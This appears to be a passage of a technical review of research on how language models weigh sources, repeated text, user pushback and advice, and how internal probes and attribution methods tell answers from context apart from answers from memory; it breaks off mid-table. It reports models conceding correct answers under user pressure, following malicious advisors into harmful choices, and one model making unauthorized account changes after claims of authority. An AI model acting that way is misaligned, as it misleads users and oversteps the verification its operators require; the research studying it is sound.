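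For questions with a right and a wrong answer, researchers can compare the change in a model's confidence after advice with the change calculated from Bayes' rule for an advisor of known accuracy. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that when the model couldn't see its first answer, advice against that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. A tester who compares two advisors should therefore have both contradict the model or both agree with it. Otherwise, the difference between them may only reflect the stronger effect of disagreement.

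### A preference between two documents

Weight of advice needs answers on a numerical scale. There is no halfway point between two professions or nationalities, so for such answers the measure has to use probabilities. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* for 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

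Schuster and colleagues started with 373 invented people, organizations, buildings and other entities from an existing dataset. They changed one attribute at a time to an equally plausible value, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, two tables describing a woman named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model has to choose A or B. When the tables had no source names, the models chose the altered values between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more believable.

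The sources were invented as well. Government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspaper names combined common American titles with fictional places. Individuals had either an ordinary first and last name or a random username with four digits. In a separate check, the models matched these names to the intended source type 98 to 100% of the time.

Let $C$ be the prompt without names and $C'$ the same prompt with source $x$ on table A and source $y$ on table B. The source preference is

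$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Schuster and colleagues average this over all pairs and both orders. Suppose a model tends to favor whichever table comes first. When the registry's table comes first, its date has a probability of 0.70 without source names and 0.80 with them, a preference of 0.10. When it comes second, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45, a preference of 0.15. The average is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points in favor of the registry. A positive value means that $x$ helped its table more than $y$ helped the other one. This value can't show whether the registry's name helped its table or the other source's name hurt the other table, so Schuster and colleagues also tested each type of source against a table marked "No source available".

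All 13 models favored the table with a source over the table without one, even if the source was only a random username. When both tables had sources, government agencies ranked first overall, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both people and social media users. Every model's preferences were also transitive. For example, a model that favored government over newspapers and newspapers over people also favored government over people. The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction, used numbers instead of letters for the answers, or removed the instruction's reference to sources.

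All models also tended to favor the more popular source when Schuster and colleagues gave newspapers a high or low circulation figure and social media users a high or low number of followers. To check whether large numbers alone caused this, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects. Most models slightly favored women over men, whereas some research on people has found the opposite.

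Because the metric subtracts probabilities, its size depends on where the model starts, which can distort comparisons over time. Suppose a source's name adds 1 to the log-odds of its answer. If the starting probability is 0.50, it rises to 0.73, a preference of 23 points. If the model almost always picks the first table and gives the second a probability of only 0.01, the same increase in log-odds raises that to about 0.03, a preference of less than 2 points. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias showed weaker source preferences, with a correlation of −0.4, and they regard their estimates as conservative. A new release with less position bias could therefore appear to prefer government sources more than the old one did, even if the names had the same effect on the log-odds. Reporting the change in log-odds alongside the probabilities would help avoid this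 mistake.

### Repeating the weaker source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the government's version one table and let the social media version appear more often, in three ways:

| How the social media version appears | Average change in preference, in points | Version the models favor |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.04 | Social media |
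| One table that names two users | 6.17 | Government |

A second table from the same user added no new evidence, yet it reversed the preference in all 13 models. Naming a second user above the same table added a witness but hardly any text, and had little effect. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared. The last row may understate the effect of a second witness, because the heading that names both users is easy to overlook. But repetition had an effect even without a witness, since most models favored an unattributed table that appeared twice over an attributed table that appeared once.

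Removing one copy changed almost nothing in the example of documents A and B. Here a rival document contradicts the copies, and removing one copy lowers support for their version by about 30 points. So a removal test can make the same duplicate look unimportant or decisive, depending on what else is in the context.

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw each pair of tables once. The copy in training, the student, saw the same pair with one of the tables repeated at random, and had to match the teacher's probabilities. The training minimized

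$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of teacher and student, $C'_U$ is the prompt without repetition, $C'_R$ is the prompt with it, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second teaches the student to ignore the extra copy.

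The training data used only newspapers and people as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, and the model was also prompted to consider credibility. For government sources against tables without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original strength. For government sources against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. So the treatment made the model more consistent but changed a source weight it was meant to preserve. Schuster and colleagues tested the treatment only on this model. A second report can be real corroboration, so how much a repeated claim should count is a separate question.

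### Asking for a rating instead

Asking a model which source it considers more credible would take much less work than measuring its choices, but the two can give different results. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as whether a certain newspaper or a certain person deserves the higher rating, and compared the answers with the same models' choices between conflicting tables. With 15 contrasts between sources, this gave 195 cases. In 139 of them, the rating favored the same source as the behavior, but significantly more strongly. In 38, the model significantly favored one source in its rating and the other in its behavior. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to choose facts attributed to younger people over those attributed to older people, but rated the older people as more credible.

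The models also agreed with each other more in their ratings than in their behavior. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.77 for the ratings and 0.59 for the behavior. A tester who relied on ratings would therefore overestimate both how strong the preferences are and how similar the models are.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found a larger contradiction, between the trust models report and the choices they make. Eight models rated their trust in human experts and in algorithms from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model gave human experts a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. Then the models saw ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor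 was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each was the better one in half of the trials, so a perfect bettor would have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it in about 70% of the bets on students' performance and on criminal reoffending. Even for heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the expert 34.6%.

The two tasks asked the question in different forms, and only the bet came with a track record. A model could therefore consistently rate experts higher in general and still bet on an algorithm that had done better. But the track record can't explain why the models also favored the algorithm on average when the expert and the algorithm were each the better performer equally often. Bo and colleagues collected these results in mid-2024, however, from models as old as GPT-3.5, and smaller models showed the contradiction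 more often.

### What invented names and two options leave out

Invented sources have a type but no history, and a real source's history can matter more than its type. Schuster and colleagues point to a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Ranking newspapers above people would give the wrong order here, because Oppenheimer was an expert on the subject. The experiments also pair equally plausible claims. In practice, one claim is often more plausible than the other, and a source's name may have much less influence when the claim is absurd. The experiments used only English text and largely American names, so the ranking may be different in other languages.

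Another limitation is that the model can only choose A or B, when the best answer to the question about Sarah Kim is probably that the registry and the social media user give different dates. Schuster and colleagues also tested a third option, "Can't be answered". Without names, its average probability ranged from 0.2% in two OLMo-2 models to 59.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. Adding names changed this probability only slightly in most models, and 11 of the 13 still placed the institutions first, so the ranking is not just a product of forcing a choice. Current assistants often reason or write an explanation, but the models in these tests did neither before answering, and nobody has shown that the preferences stay the same when models can.

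### Speakers with something to gain

A source can be well informed and still have a reason to mislead. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for being alert to this possibility. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested it first with a two-player counting game. The second player could revise an estimate after seeing either a number the first player offered as advice or the first player's actual answer, "spied" by the second player. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further toward the spied answer than toward the advice, as people do. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved much further in both conditions, covering more than 60% of the distance in three of four cases. People moved 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers.

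The next experiment varied the speaker's motive directly. Someone recommends a product, a property or a treatment, and the prompt states the speaker's relationship to the listener and any payment for the recommendation. A model from psychology describes how such a speaker would value the listener's action $a$:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda) R_S(a)$$

$R_L$ is the benefit to the listener, $R_S$ is the benefit to the speaker, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. Suppose a product would lower the listener's well-being by 5 points and benefit the speaker by 20. For a close friend with $\lambda = 0.9$, the joint value is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 20 = −2.5, so the friend has no reason to recommend it. For a stranger with $\lambda = 0.2$, the joint value is +15. Because the stranger would recommend even a bad product, the stranger's recommendation is weak evidence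 that the product is good.

Wu and colleagues asked each language model to rate the speaker's trustworthiness, the incentive and the product, and calculated how well the first two ratings predicted the third. In these short scenarios, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four large models of the time, including GPT-4o, about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. They then repeated the experiment with 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, without the brand names, and the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but none exceeded 0.31.

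Long transcripts gave worse results than short ones, which suggests that irrelevant detail distracts the models from the motive. The format may also have contributed. In the short scenarios, each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, where it was obvious that only these two things varied, but it rated the adverts in separate conversations. An assistant that reads a single sponsored page has no such comparison to draw its attention to the motive.

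Newer models are vulnerable too. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam. Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% on average. Advice from a malicious advisor, played by GPT-5, lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and advice from a helpful one raised it by 19.9. When asked to rate the value of the suggested action from −1 to 1, the models gave an average of −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. They therefore often took harmful actions despite rating them negatively on average. This experiment doesn't isolate trust in the source, because the content of the advice changed along with the advisor's motive, and the prompt called both advisors external.

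A warning comes closer to changing only the source. Robinson and colleagues told the models that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if they thought it was correct. Success rose by 18.1 points with the malicious advisor but fell by 15.6 with the helpful one. The warning seems to have made the models rely less on all advice, by a similar amount, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

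They also built a program that keeps the advice away from the model while it chooses. The program asks the model for its own choice and, separately, for the value $v$ of the advised action. It then updates its trust in the advisor, $\lambda$, which starts at 0.5:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(p - \lambda)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the advisor is helpful, calculated by Bayes' rule with likelihoods of $(1+v)/2$ for a helpful advisor and $(1-v)/2$ for a malicious one. When the two choices differ, the program follows the advice only if $\lambda$ exceeds the model's usual success rate. This rule raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 points, twice as much as the warning did, but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice because the program can reject good suggestions. For example, if the model values a good suggestion at 0.5, then $p = 0.75$ and trust rises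 only to 0.56. If the model's usual success rate is 0.70, the program ignores the suggestion.

To separate general caution from real discrimination, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. Let $H$ be the rate at which a model gives in to a user who is right and $F$ the rate for a user who is wrong. The sensitivity is

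$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones has a $d'$ of 1.68. One that gives in to 95% and 70% accepts more corrections but has a $d'$ of only 1.12. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of challenges of both kinds, too many to estimate its sensitivity.

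Five of the seven models were more willing to give in when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones could have used them to tell right users from wrong ones, but sensitivity fell in four models. An instruction to change an answer only on evidence that survives checking had much the same effect as the warning in *Under the Influence*. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced Llama's acceptance of correct challenges from 99% to 38%.

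Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer service agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never made or claimed to make an unauthorized change in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B did so in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 cases followed a claim of authority. Yet Llama had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure, so the ease with which a user can change a model's answers poorly predicts what actions the user can get it to take.

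## Reading from internal states whether an answer came from the context or from memory

The second assistant still answered 31 March after the tester deleted the policy document, so it could recall the date from memory. While the document was there, the assistant may have copied the date from it or recalled the date without using the document. A deletion test gives the same result in both cases.

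Trinh and colleagues found that four attribution methods performed close to chance, and call for new methods that can separate the contribution of the context from that of memory. Any difference between the two must lie in the computation between the prompt and the answer, so researchers examine the model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, including the hidden states and the outputs of the attention heads.

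Reading a model's internal states requires more access than deleting a document does. The tester has to run the model on their own computers or get the provider's help, because OpenAI's service, for example, returns GPT-6 Sol's text but not its hidden states. So published experiments use open-weight models, mostly small ones. The numbers in a hidden state also have no standard meaning, so researchers have to learn for each model family which combination of them carries information about the answer's source.

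### A direction that switches between the two

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from the context or from memory. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The correct answer is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. Pair accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the model gets both answers right. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B reached pair accuracies of 85 to 95%.

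The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on both prompts, copied some activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama, which has 32 layers, copying only the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token of the prompt switched the answer from London to Paris, or back. But London became probable only after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source the model follows, and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

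If the decision is a simple either-or, a single number in the hidden state might represent it. Let $h$ be the hidden state after layer 16 and $u$ a list of coefficients of the same length, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The product $u^\top h$ is one number, the coordinate of $h$ along the direction $u$. The matrix $P = uu^\top$ picks out the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, and $I - P$ picks out everything else. Minder and colleagues took the hidden state $h_t$ from one prompt and replaced only its part along $u$ with the part from the other prompt's state $h_s$:

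$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

Suppose the coordinate is 5 with the instruction to listen and −4 with the instruction to ignore. Patching takes the state from the prompt with the instruction to listen and changes only its coordinate, from 5 to −4.

To learn $u$, they kept the model's parameters fixed and minimized

$$J(P) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde{p}(a_{s_n} \mid t_n; P, s_n),$$

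where $\tilde{p}$ is the patched model's probability and $a_{s_n}$ is the correct answer to the prompt that supplied the new coordinate. The search thus finds the direction along which a swap most reliably makes the model answer as if it had received the opposite instruction.

After finding the direction, Minder and colleagues deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate along that direction in one layer, using 6 to make the model answer from the context and −6 to make it answer from memory. The fine-tuned Llama solved 83% of pairs this way, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no intervention.

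The same direction worked in versions of Llama that had never been trained on the task. With steering, the ordinary chat version solved 73% of pairs, significantly more than with a written instruction. The base model, which has had no post-training, solved none on its own, but with ten worked examples in the prompt it did better with steering than with instructions. Steering worked relatively poorly in a base model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because its parameters had moved furthest from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction. Gemma and Mistral have their own directions, which also transfer between versions.

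A tester can also read the coordinate without changing it. In Llama, the versions that solved more pairs also showed a wider gap between the coordinate's values under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908, so the models seem to set this coordinate themselves when they follow an instruction. However, the steering experiments tested only one value for the context and one for memory, and a value halfway between them need not mean that the answer draws equally on both. The direction also treats the context as a single source, so reading it can't show whether an answer came from the expenses policy or the old web page.

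Minder and colleagues also mention that steering and fine-tuning work less well when the model cannot copy the answer from the context. Suppose the question is (5 + 1)/2. If the context states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model only has to repeat the 7. If it states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to calculate with the false claim, which it does less reliably. Many questions to an expenses assistant also require a calculation from the context, such as how many days an employee has left to file a claim.

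### Two routes inside the model

Later work suggests that answers from the context and answers from memory take partly separate routes through the model. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) sorts attention heads into in-context heads, which read instructions and retrieve information from the prompt, and parametric heads. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced knowledge about named people and things when the two sources conflict, and found that knowledge from the context and from the parameters passes through largely different attention circuits. Both signals are then present in the hidden state, and neither directly suppresses the other.

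*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked the same question after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. It cites an experiment in which six models failed to give the trained answer in more than 60% of such cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. The paper calls this suppression, but a model can fail to give an answer that is still present in its hidden states, so the result is compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues.

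*Three Regimes* is less convincing when it explains the suppression. It attributes the effect to attention heads that fail to retain information from the context and feed-forward layers that overwrite the context with trained knowledge. Both mechanisms would reduce the context's influence on the answer. That could explain why an assistant answers without using the expenses policy, but it hardly explains why a passage about poetry would stop the assistant from recalling a film director.

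### Tracing a difference to heads and layers

A removal test can also be the starting point for an internal measurement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, first remove each sentence in turn, as leave-one-out does. Their method, ARC-JSD, then compares the model's complete next-token probabilities with and without the sentence, where leave-one-out considers only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, it is

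$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and lies between 0, for identical probabilities, and 1, for probabilities with no overlap. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ alone has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a token that was possible with the sentence has a probability of zero without it. A sentence's score is the sum over all tokens of the response:

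$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j} \text{JSD}\big(p(r_j \mid C, Q) \,\|\, p(r_j \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, Q)\big)$$

Here $p(r_j \mid \cdot)$ is the probabilities of all tokens at position $j$ of the response. Deleting the policy lowers the probability of 31 March from 0.80 to 0.10 for the first assistant and from 0.80 to 0.75 for the second. If the date is a single token and all the remaining probability goes to one other date, the divergence is about 0.40 bits for the first assistant and less than 0.003 bits for the second.

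In one test, Qwen2-1.5B used a Wikipedia article to answer how many wings a mosquito has. ARC-JSD gave the highest score to the article's sentence that mentions "a pair of wings". In the response, "A mosquito has two wings", the word "two", which answers the question, contributed the most to that score.

ARC-JSD needs as many runs as leave-one-out, so ContextCite with 32 runs takes less compute when the context has more than 32 sentences. On three sets of questions, ARC-JSD was on average about 10.7% more accurate than the methods it was compared with, including ContextCite. But accuracy here means agreement with a list of sentences that support the correct answer, while ARC-JSD is meant to find the sentences that caused the model's answer. If the model answered from memory and didn't need the listed sentence, the test would count that as an error.

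To trace a difference inside the model, ARC-JSD takes the highest-scoring sentence and compares the output of every attention head with and without it. It does the same for the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in each layer. This is a feed-forward part that processes each position separately, and researchers associate it with stored knowledge. The output of a head is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so ARC-JSD applies the "logit lens", which converts it into next-token probabilities as if it were the model's final hidden state. For head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the score is

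$$\text{JSD}^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j} \text{JSD}\big(p^{\ell,h}(r_j \mid C, Q) \,\|\, p^{\ell,h}(r_j \mid C \setminus \{c_{\text{top}}\}, Q)\big).$$

The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers, and the highest-scoring MLPs were in the middle and later layers. In the mosquito example, the MLPs of the last few layers raised the probability of several words of the answer. Some of these words appeared in Chinese in earlier layers and in English only near the last layer, probably because Qwen's training data contain a lot of Chinese.

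To test whether these heads matter, Li and colleagues disabled the ten that scored highest. This changed the output by 2.23 on their scale, compared with 1.53 for disabling ten random heads. The difference is modest given how widely the results for random heads varied (standard deviation 0.76).

A second check used semantic gain, which is positive if a component moves the prediction closer to the response. In Qwen2-7B, the researchers weakened the five highest-scoring heads and MLPs to as little as 70% of their strength when their semantic gain was negative. The share of answers that contradicted a correct passage fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, while a measure of factual accuracy barely changed. Weakening random components lowered the share only to 12.7% and hurt accuracy. This is better evidence because weakening the high-scoring components changed how often the answers followed the context.

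Because the method begins by deleting one sentence at a time, it can miss reliance on repeated information, as leave-one-out does. Li and colleagues suggest marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they interpret as a sign that the answer came from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. The second assistant's answer would be marked this way, correctly under that interpretation. But documents A and B state the same answer, so each would score less than 0.001 bits, and the answer would also be marked "low-evidence" although it depends almost entirely on them. The trace through heads and layers would then start from a sentence whose removal has little effect.

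### A probe with known answers

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the hidden state and outputs the probability that the answer came from memory. Once trained, it needs no deletions. Training data is hard to get because someone has to know where each answer came from. Earlier probes were trained on examples where the context contradicted the model's memory. If the context gave London as the answer and the model answered London, the answer counted as coming from the context. Brink, Boer and Ulmer object that such a probe may learn how the model resolves disagreements, which is of little use when the sources agree.

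Their program, AttriWiki, instead creates prompts in which only one source has the answer. It picks out names of people, places and other things in passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, then asks the model for each name in three ways without showing the passage. If the model gives the name at least once, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrites the passage without it, so the model being tested has to recall it. If the model never gives the name, the name stays in the passage and a different one is removed, so that both kinds of passage have something missing. The model answers by completing a cue such as "The … is called". AttriWiki produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

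The main probe blends the hidden states $h_\ell$ of all layers, using learned shares $\alpha_\ell$ that add up to 1, and applies logistic regression:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p(\text{memory}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each class and then averages the two classes. A perfect score is 1. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token of the answer. It did better at the last token of the name, where a version with a small neural network reached 0.96. A classifier given only the words of the passage scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording is enough to predict some of the labels, but far from all.

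In Llama, the probe that reads the first token draws most on layer 16, the same layer where Minder and colleagues found their direction. This may be a coincidence, because many kinds of information are easiest to read in the middle layers.

The training data leave room for shortcuts. In every example from memory, the model knows the name and the name is absent from the prompt. In every example from the context, the model doesn't know the name and the name is present. A probe could score well by detecting either of these things and nothing about the source. Brink and colleagues therefore tried it on other questions, most of them from SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs, and WebQuestions, a set without paragraphs:

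| Question | Expected source | Probe's result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact, with the paragraph that states it | Context | 92 to over 99% context |
| General question without a paragraph | Memory | 96 to over 99% memory |
| Known fact, with an irrelevant paragraph | Memory | 92% memory |
| Known fact, with the paragraph that states it | Either | 87% context |

A probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a paragraph would also classify the first two rows correctly, but the third row rules out that explanation. The fourth row shows that the probe doesn't simply detect whether the model has memorized the fact, since it would then have output "memory".

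The results in all four rows could still come from a shortcut in which the probe detects whether the answer appears somewhere in the prompt. To test this, Brink and colleagues inserted paragraphs that contained the answer word for word in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and the score of the probe with a small neural network fell to 0.54, close to chance. Repeated words therefore explain part of the linear probe's success but probably not all of it. The researchers didn't check that the paragraphs were irrelevant, and the model may sometimes have copied the answer from them, in which case "context" was the correct label.

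When a prompt contained a false statement that contradicted the model's knowledge, the linear probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81. This was better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts, but well below the linear probe's own results elsewhere. Errors were up to 70% more frequent when the model needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated the context, and about 30% more frequent when the model needed the context but the probe indicated memory. Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source.

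If the fourth row is correct, the second assistant probably copied 31 March from the policy document. This wouldn't contradict the deletion test, which showed very little reliance, because the probe estimates which route the model took, while the deletion test shows whether another route was available. Making this distinction is the main thing internal measurement could add, but when both sources contain the answer, no one has an independent record of the route to check the probe against.

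The method also works best for short factual answers that contain a clear name, and Brink and colleagues expect it to struggle with more natural text. A new release usually needs a new probe and new training data because the set of known names changes, so a difference between two releases could come from the probes.

### Traces of the training data

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to the same problem. The title refers to a model's ability to repeat a document's content from memory and appear to have read it. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, tries to detect whether a passage was in the model's training data, since only then could the model have memorized it. The name comes from reality monitoring in psychology, the ability to tell memories of things perceived from memories of things imagined.

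The method runs the model with and without the passage and subtracts the two hidden states at the last token. In each layer $\ell$, it then reduces the difference to one number, its coordinate along the direction $v_\ell$ in which such differences vary most:

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\ v_\ell \rangle$$

Logistic regression combines the numbers from 10 to 23 layers. The results are in AUC, the probability that a random passage from the training data scores higher than a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

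The full method, which compares two runs, scored between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on 250 Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA benchmark. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60. But a classifier that read only the hidden state of the passage, from a single run, averaged 0.76 against the full method's 0.84, and beat it on both versions of Llama. Much of the signal therefore comes from the passage itself rather than from how the model uses it. The scores are also unstable, since the score for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.78 in the main results and 0.96 in a later comparison on the same benchmark.

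Yu and colleagues say the method doesn't show which source produced a particular answer. A model may read an answer from the context even if the passage was in its training data, and it may recall the facts in a new passage from memory because they appeared elsewhere in that data.

The method may also not detect training data at all. Suppose every passage from the training data is about football and every new one is about chess. A classifier can then separate them perfectly by recognizing the topic, so its score doesn't measure memory. To rule out this confound, a tester would need passages about both topics in each group.

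WikiMIA may have a confound of this kind because it divides its passages by date. Those in the training group come from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017 and the new ones from after 1 February 2018, so a classifier might recognize recent events instead of unfamiliar text. When Yu and colleagues compared each older passage with the newer one most similar in topic, the scores of three models changed by less than 0.06. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but the passages still differed in date.

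On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method failed, with three models scoring between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues explain that MIMIR draws its two groups from different collections of text, which confounds training membership with origin, and they conclude that the method works only if the groups are otherwise alike. This explanation is hard to accept because a difference in origin should make the groups easier to separate, as with football and chess, and the classifier was free to use it. If MIMIR's groups were closely matched, the failure would instead mean that the method has no signal once the easy differences are gone, and its success on WikiMIA may have come from the dates. The models may also never have seen some of the passages labeled as training data, since the labels record only likely exposure, which nobody has verified. The published experiments don't settle which explanation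 is right.

### Readable and used

Even a probe without confounds can read information that doesn't affect the answer, which researchers describe as decodable but not used. A hidden state contains information about the text so far, such as its language and style, and much of it has no effect on the next word. For example, the expenses assistant's hidden state may record that the policy came in a developer message. A probe could read this perfectly, and the assistant might still give the same date if that record were erased.

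Yu and colleagues offer a partial test. They added random noise to the hidden states in selected layers and measured the effect on their classifier. With noise in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-14B, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.54. They call this causal evidence, and it does show that the information the classifier reads depends on those layers, but they did not measure the effect on the model's answer. Noise in the first eight layers severely degraded the classifier's performance in all three models, which is unsurprising because all later layers depend on them. A more precise intervention, replacing the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without the passage, changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

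Minder and colleagues ran the stronger test by changing one coordinate, which switched the answer between London and Paris. The direction can therefore affect which source the model uses, at least when the sources conflict. A researcher could run the same test on the AttriWiki probe by taking a prompt where the paragraph and the model's memory give different answers, shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction $w$, and checking whether the answer switches. If only the probe's reading changed, the probe would still be a useful indicator, but it might stop working after an update that leaves the model's behavior the same. A monitor could then report drift where there was none.

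Sorting answers into context and memory also doesn't show which speaker in the context the model attributes a passage to. Research in 2026 found that models' internal representations of who is speaking depend more on how the text sounds than on its role label, so a monitor that relies on the labels may attribute an influence to the wrong source.

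## Recognising a reliable source and being moved by it

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that has no effect on the answer. The same can be true of information the model states correctly when asked. The expenses assistant may name the policy document as the best authority on the deadline and still give the date from the old web page. Two experiments from 2026 measured this gap, one with sources' track records and the other with faulty statistics.

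### The same reports with the track records exchanged

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional cases in which the evidence conflicts. In one case, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Each source has made eight earlier reports that someone later checked. One source was right seven times and the other four times, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The researchers then swapped the two track records and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

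They asked 13 models about each case in separate requests. One request asks which source has the better record. Another asks which cabinet the evidence supports, and the model can't see what it answered about the records. The effect of the exchange is

$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid LH) - \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid HL)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's choice and $B$ is one of the two answers, say the lower cabinet. In condition $LH$ the source that supports $B$ has the better record, and in $HL$ it has the worse one. Suppose a model chooses the lower cabinet in 20% of cases under $HL$ and in 53% under $LH$. The effect is then 33 percentage points. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one whose choices never depend on the records scores 0.

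The benchmark measures the effects of other features in the same way, by changing one feature and comparing the choices. The table shows results for the 300 most closely matched cases:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Track record | Independence | Time of event | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
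| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
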